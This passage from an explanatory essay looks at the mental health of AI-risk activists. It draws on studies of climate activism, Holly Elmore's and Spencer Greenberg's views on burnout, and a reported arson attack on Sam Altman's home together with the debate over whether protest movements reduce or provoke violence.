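To separate these possibilities, researchers would ideally survey people before they become activists and keep surveying those who quit. Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*. They surveyed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35, of whom 151 were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 were not, and repeated the survey after six and twelve months.

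After six months, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing, more hope about the climate, closer social connections and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety than members of the comparison group who had started with the same scores. But the activists, unlike the volunteers, were also more distressed about climate change. By twelve months this extra distress had gone, and thoughts about the climate interfered less with the daily lives of the activists and volunteers than with those of the comparison group.

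The participants were already active when the study began, so its first six months were not their first six months of activism. An activist could reasonably hope for a similar pattern, with a harder first half-year followed by relief, but the study doesn't show that new activists experience it. The second survey also took place during the hottest summer on record, when British activists were facing long prison sentences. These conditions could explain the temporary rise in distress.

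The size of the benefit is also odd. At the start, the activists and volunteers were 1.9 points ahead on a wellbeing scale that runs from 7 to 35, although some had presumably been active for years. Six months later they were a further 5.6 points ahead, adjusted for starting scores. Over the full year the gain was only 2.2 points, and the differences in hope, social connection and general depression and anxiety symptoms were no longer distinguishable from zero. It's hard to see why activism would suddenly help so much and then lose most of its effect. Some of the six-month jump may reflect the season or who stayed in the study.

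Only 127 of the 241 participants completed the third survey. To adjust for this, Thompson and colleagues gave more weight to remaining participants who were similar in age, income and other characteristics to those who had dropped out. This corrects the results if young or poor people were more likely to drop out, but not if the unhappiest activists of a given age and income were.

Increased social connection accounted for about 13% of the wellbeing benefit, but people whose connections grew more also tended to have more climate distress later. Perhaps friends in a movement make people's lives better while also keeping them aware of the threat. The activists' own descriptions are compatible with this. One said that dread and anger "start to fade a little bit" as people get more involved, and another felt "ever more daunted by the scale of what needs to happen".

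None of these studies randomly assigned people to activism, which would be the best way to test whether it calms them. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Benoit and colleagues in which climate content that offered no way to act reduced hope and increased anxiety, while messages about action were protective. But the participants were adolescents watching short videos, so the trial is closer to the research on fear appeals than to a test of activism.

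### How far this applies to AI

The threats from climate change and AI are both global, and one person can do very little about either except through politics. Company, meaning and a sense of control could plausibly help an AI activist for the same reasons as a climate activist.

AI activism also differs from climate activism, mostly in ways that make relief less certain. Every tonne of carbon that stays in the ground reduces the harm a little, so a climate activist can value partial success. If a pause fails and someone builds a lethal AI a year later, the pause will have given people more time but saved nobody in the end. Environmental volunteers also spend time in nature, which participants in the UK study valued, whereas PauseAI volunteers spend much of their time on emails and Discord. Climate activists can find a group in most large towns, while PauseAI US had about 30 local groups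 at the time of the Washington PauseCon and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year.

The people in the studies also had fairly mild symptoms. The average student in the American survey reported symptoms of climate anxiety between "never" and "rarely". Someone with nightmares and weeks of rumination, as sam had, is more like the 47 students with both elevated climate anxiety and probable depression or an anxiety disorder. The researchers only analysed what these students wrote, so we don't know whether activism would have helped them. One student wished for a climate group to talk to but found it hard to meet people during the pandemic.

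### The objection to activism as therapy

Even if activism relieves distress, choosing it for that reason could be a mistake. People who choose actions by how they feel afterwards will probably favour those that are sociable and quickly finished. Making signs with friends is more soothing than working on a draft regulation, but the regulation may matter more. In a discussion of the Washington conference, a critic of PauseAI argued that artificial general intelligence is coming and that people should focus on alignment research. If that is right, a volunteer could feel much better after a protest while neglecting more useful work.

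Some also worry that activism can hide a problem that needs treatment. One LessWrong writer describes much of the community's fear of AI as an addiction that distracts people from older emotional pain, and thinks there is basically no point in their working on AI risk until they have faced that pain. A commenter knew two people whose fear for the environment seemed to mask anxiety or panic attacks. They blamed the state of the planet when they could have seen a doctor.

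This is surely true of some people, but several readers said it wasn't true of them. Another replied that people can do good work while gradually coming to terms with their emotions, and that most important work in history was probably done that way. Dealing with one's trauma first can also become an endless project. The volunteer already allows for the real danger by advising people to use ordinary mental health care alongside activism.

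The objection that relief depends on believing the action works is harder to answer. PauseAI's *Take action* tells readers that "Your actions matter more than you think" and calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered". A person who feels better because of such claims has a motive not to examine them. If they later conclude that the emails achieved nothing, the relief may disappear. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that activism that fails to reach its goals can increase distress and despair. A fatalist in sam's thread thought it better to detach from the start, arguing that a disease you can try to fight is in a way crueller than an untreatable one.

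But an activist only needs to believe that the odds can improve. That belief keeps the Phoenix volunteer going, even though he or she thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon. Similarly, in research that Kieft reviews, people who doubted that humanity would do enough about climate change were more likely to act, while those who thought the outcome was up to God or nature were less likely to.

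Relief can also be a by-product of work that someone chose for other reasons. After the evening in the shower, the volunteer resolved to do whatever seemed most useful, even if they really didn't want to. They have since met their state and federal representatives. They say that one meeting led Stacey Travers, an Arizona legislator, to draft and introduce an AI transparency bill, and that repeated contact with Congressman Greg Stanton's office moved him from talking about beating China to being interested in a global treaty. The volunteer may be overestimating their influence, and a bill that has been introduced may never pass. Still, other people can check bills and politicians' statements, whereas they can't check a volunteer's sense of relief.

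Some activists take part for reasons other than relieving their distress. Meindertsma doesn't enjoy the work, and the volunteer keeps giving talks despite getting anxious before them.

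## Burnout, urgency and the danger of acting alone

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who founded and leads PauseAI US, thinks some people who fear AI are making themselves miserable without achieving anything. They try to keep the danger in mind at all times and refuse to live normally, as though that were a way of fighting back. Elmore has felt this impulse herself. She calls the struggle futile because it happens entirely in the campaigner's head.

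Elmore also thinks panic makes people worse at the work. Protests take a lot of cooperation and start small, so people drawn to PauseAI US often get frustrated with them. They would rather make a tweet or video that goes viral, which they could do alone within weeks, but she expects little from such projects. Her own strategy takes roughly three to six years, with some benefits along the way. People tell her this shows she isn't taking the problem seriously. She replies that they are confusing seriousness with urgency, and that they pull calmer colleagues back into the panic.

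Elmore suspects that many people she knows tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, because by then they will have either won or died. People who believe this can justify any amount of overwork, since they see no need to save strength for a fourth year. She writes that some people are so burnt out that they can come to see an upside in dying. Anyone who has reached that point urgently needs help from a doctor or a crisis line.

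She recommends steady work within a good life instead. She thinks campaigners should look after themselves, enjoy what is good now and do their small part in a widely shared effort that may still fail. She rejects "heroic responsibility", the idea that there must be some way for one person to fix the problem, and says that if the world ends, it won't be the campaigners' fault. The PauseAI volunteer who broke down in the shower over not doing enough might have found this a relief.

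A commenter asked Elmore whether she meant that nobody should work on the scenarios in which superintelligence arrives soonest. She replied by asking whether people were really working on those scenarios, or just panicking and talking themselves out of anything that takes longer. She said that if nothing could work within three years, which she didn't claim, they should stop wasting time on quick projects and do slower ones.

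That is true, but it doesn't cover the case where something quick might work. Suppose there is an even chance that superintelligence arrives within three years. A quick project would help equally either way, while a slow one would help only if superintelligence arrives later. The slow project then has to be more than twice as effective to be the better choice. If the chance of an early arrival is 80%, it has to be more than five times as effective. Elmore's plan needs a smaller advantage because it should do some good from the start, but a calm person who expects superintelligence in two years could still prefer the quick project. Some of the people she thinks are panicking may just disagree with her about when superintelligence will arrive.

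Her advice about how to live doesn't depend on those dates, because constant panic is no more useful to someone with three years left than to someone with thirty.

### Strain among people who work on large risks

Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Meindertsma in 2024, has since surveyed about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider especially important. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on such causes. 80,000 Hours' *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026) summarises his findings.

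The median respondent reported six psychological problems. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). About half (52%) said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were still functioning, but they struggled to rest and stay motivated.

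These numbers are rough. Even if the 80 people were a random sample, the burnout figure could easily be off by 11 percentage points in either direction. People who are struggling may also be keener to answer a survey about it, while those who burnt out and left are probably missing. We also don't know how much higher the figures are than for groups such as nurses or the founders of small companies.

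Only 22% of respondents reported a fear of death, the least common of the nine problems in the summary. The figure may be higher among people who work on AI, since some respondents work on animal welfare, which gives them no special reason to fear for their own lives. But the most common problems are ones that any conscientious person with too much to do might have. This suggests that much of the strain comes from how people work, which they can change even if the danger remains.

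Some respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety, which fits the volunteer's view that action is the antidote to anxiety. This is compatible with the high rate of burnout, because work can relieve dread in the first months and still exhaust people after a few years.

Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of action and does harm when it lasts for years. He compares campaigners to Olympic athletes, who rest because they want to win. He roughly estimates output as time multiplied by efficiency and by the importance of the task. Someone who goes from 40 to 60 hours a week and becomes 40% less efficient gets less done than before, since 60 × 0.6 equals 36 hours at their earlier efficiency.

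Much of his advice is practical:

- Choose a few trusted sources of news and check them at set times. Most alarming updates only revive a fear the reader already had.
- Replace scrolling with something that meets the same need and leaves you glad you did it. If the need is rest, more work is not a substitute.
- Experiment in small ways with motives other than guilt, such as curiosity or working with a friend.
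- Treat poor sleep or fading motivation as a reason to get help early. Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to rate them among the most helpful things they had done.

Luisa Rodriguez disagreed with part of this. She felt that a great deal of fear was proportionate to the problem, and that guilt made her work harder. When Greenberg asked where she would set a dial controlling her fear, she said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. It's a good question because it separates how bad the danger is from how much fear is useful, and a person can answer it without becoming less convinced of the risk.

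Greenberg also recommends acceptance, by which he means that people stop fighting reality in their heads and do what they can, like a patient who accepts poor odds and tries to improve them. Luisa Rodriguez described her own version, in which she feels sad about the futures where nothing she does could help, lets them go and acts as if she lives in one where her actions could help. Greenberg added that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that people don't need a high probability of success to have hope.

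### Support that isn't campaigning

Chris Scammell, who had spent three years as chief operating officer of the AI safety company Conjecture, held an online event for PauseAI's Discord community called *Heaven, Hell, and Mechanics*, about staying well while thinking about existential risk. In the announcement, he wrote that he had gone through fear, grief, zeal, loneliness and awe over AI, and had come out feeling better and more capable than ever. He wished he'd had a map earlier and thought he now had the beginnings of one. The event covered how to function in a world that seems to be crumbling, how to control one's attention, and how to unify the spiritual and the material. The events page lists 20 attendees. Scammell offered them company and a method without asking them to lobby anyone, but his own recovery is weak evidence that the method works for others.

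The Undenial Club, a peer group in San Francisco, holds a monthly discussion on living with the prospect of extinction. Its Meetup description compares expert warnings about AI to a terminal cancer diagnosis. The group proposes to take the experts at their word and talk about the resulting emotions, above all denial. It doesn't debate timelines or who is right.

That rule makes sense for a support group. Greenberg similarly thinks that asking people to re-examine the evidence, a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, is unhelpful for those who have already thought hard about x-risk. But the two experts quoted by the group's founder disagree. Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within twenty years, while Eliezer Yudkowsky tells people they are already "walking dead". Only Yudkowsky's view resembles a terminal diagnosis. A patient with a 90% chance of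 surviving the next twenty years has a serious worry, but also good reason to save for retirement. Someone who joins the group with Hinton's estimate could leave feeling as if they held Yudkowsky's.

In its guide to running a local group, PauseAI recommends finding a partner, meeting new volunteers one-on-one, and holding potlucks and game nights. It also advises organisers to decide how many hours a week they want to spend and to avoid taking on too much. Organisers who have difficulties can ask for advice in a Discord channel.

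The guide doesn't cover burnout or distress. The closest passage, on groups that fizzle out, attributes waning interest to low motivation, unsuitable tasks or people finding that volunteering isn't for them. The remedies are to give volunteers more say, do fun things together, match people with tasks they enjoy and keep recruiting to replace those who leave. Several of these would probably help prevent burnout too. But organisers who follow the guide will check how volunteers are getting on with their tasks, and may not ask how they are coping. They will also have told recruits that "We might not have much time", a line from PauseAI's sample pitch. That may well be true, but it encourages the hurry that Elmore then has to talk people out of.

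### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Elmore's complaint about people who prefer to act alone concerns tweets and videos. In April 2026, PauseAI had to respond to something much worse.

Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that authorities allege he struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Authorities also say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

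He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. His parents said in a statement reported by Newsday (2026) that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health issues. His lawyer called the episode a mental health crisis and said his client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI.

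The prosecution describes weeks of planning. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* covers the hearing at which a judge ordered the suspect to stay in jail until trial. The defence said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had strong support from his family and church. The prosecutor answered that this support had not stopped him. The judge accepted that the suspect might be seriously ill but considered him a danger to the public.

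At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which lets a defendant receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not pursuing it for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). They said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether he was guilty.

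PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and all violence, and describes the suspect's connection with the movement. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. He held no role and took part in no events or campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, as is standard after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them.

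*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a December 2025 post on the server that was linked to him: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer urging people to write to Congress could have posted the same words, though they sound ominous now. He had also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he received a firm yes and never posted there again.

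### Whether a movement channels fear or creates it

PauseAI argues that people who are afraid for their future look for ways to act, and that the movement gives them a peaceful way to do so. It says the alternative to such movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that non-violent organising gives people something other than violence to do.

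This is plausible, but PauseAI offers no evidence for it. The part about silence is also hard to reconcile with its psychology page, which says that most people respond to the danger with denial or inaction. Very frightened people may be different, but many of them also avoid the news or talk to a friend. Only a tiny fraction would attack anyone, whether or not a movement existed.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames "apocalyptic AI rhetoric", which she told Goldman can radicalise anxious young followers who want a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but says Elmore raises the stakes by talking of doom. PauseAI calls it opportunistic to use the attack against peaceful advocates. Elmore says her organisation vets its volunteers and explicitly prohibits violence, and that the suspect got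 no further than the public server.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, takes a position between the two. He warns against confusing groups that want to regulate technology with those that want to destroy it, and thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He also thinks that ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment and, in a few people, extremism. His example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them. If he is right, a peaceful movement may need occasional successes to keep its angriest supporters from turning to violence.

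The suspect's history fits both accounts. It fits PauseAI's because he was on the edge of the movement and had none of the close contact with other members that is supposed to restrain people. It fits Weiss-Blatt's because he had spent two years in a community that warns of extinction, and the document attributed to him used the same language. Psychosis might explain more than either account. Altman suggested another influence, a critical New Yorker profile of him from the same week, according to SFist (2026). It is also not settled whether the suspect acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were considering whether he had had help, and were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

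More facts about him wouldn't settle the argument, because both claims are about how many attacks would happen if the movement were different. Both claims can also be true. Suppose that without any movement, 100,000 people would be terrified of AI and one in 50,000 of them would turn violent, which makes two attacks. Now suppose a movement triples the number of terrified people but, by giving them company and peaceful things to do, cuts the rate to one in 150,000. There would still be two attacks, but Weiss-Blatt would be right that the rhetoric frightened more people, and PauseAI would be right that organising made each of them less dangerous. With other numbers, the movement could prevent attacks or cause them. Nobody has measured how many people are terrified or what share of them turn violent, and attacks that a movement prevents don't get reported.

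A second case is harder for PauseAI because it involves an organiser. Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI after Elmore expelled him and his co-founder from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026. If these reports are accurate, Kirchner had colleagues, peaceful things to do and people urging restraint, and they weren't enough. The group may have made him more restrained while he belonged to it, but we can't observe that either.

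Both cases also show a limit to what a peaceful movement can do for the people it most needs to reach. PauseAI and Stop AI have good reasons to warn, ban and expel people who talk about violence, since tolerating them would endanger others and discredit everyone else. But a person they turn away loses the company and the peaceful outlets that are supposed to make desperate acts less likely. A moderator's warning can hardly solve this, so the movement would also need someone to notice that a member is getting worse and help them find treatment. According to his lawyer, though, the suspect in San Francisco had already been seeing a psychiatrist for about two months.
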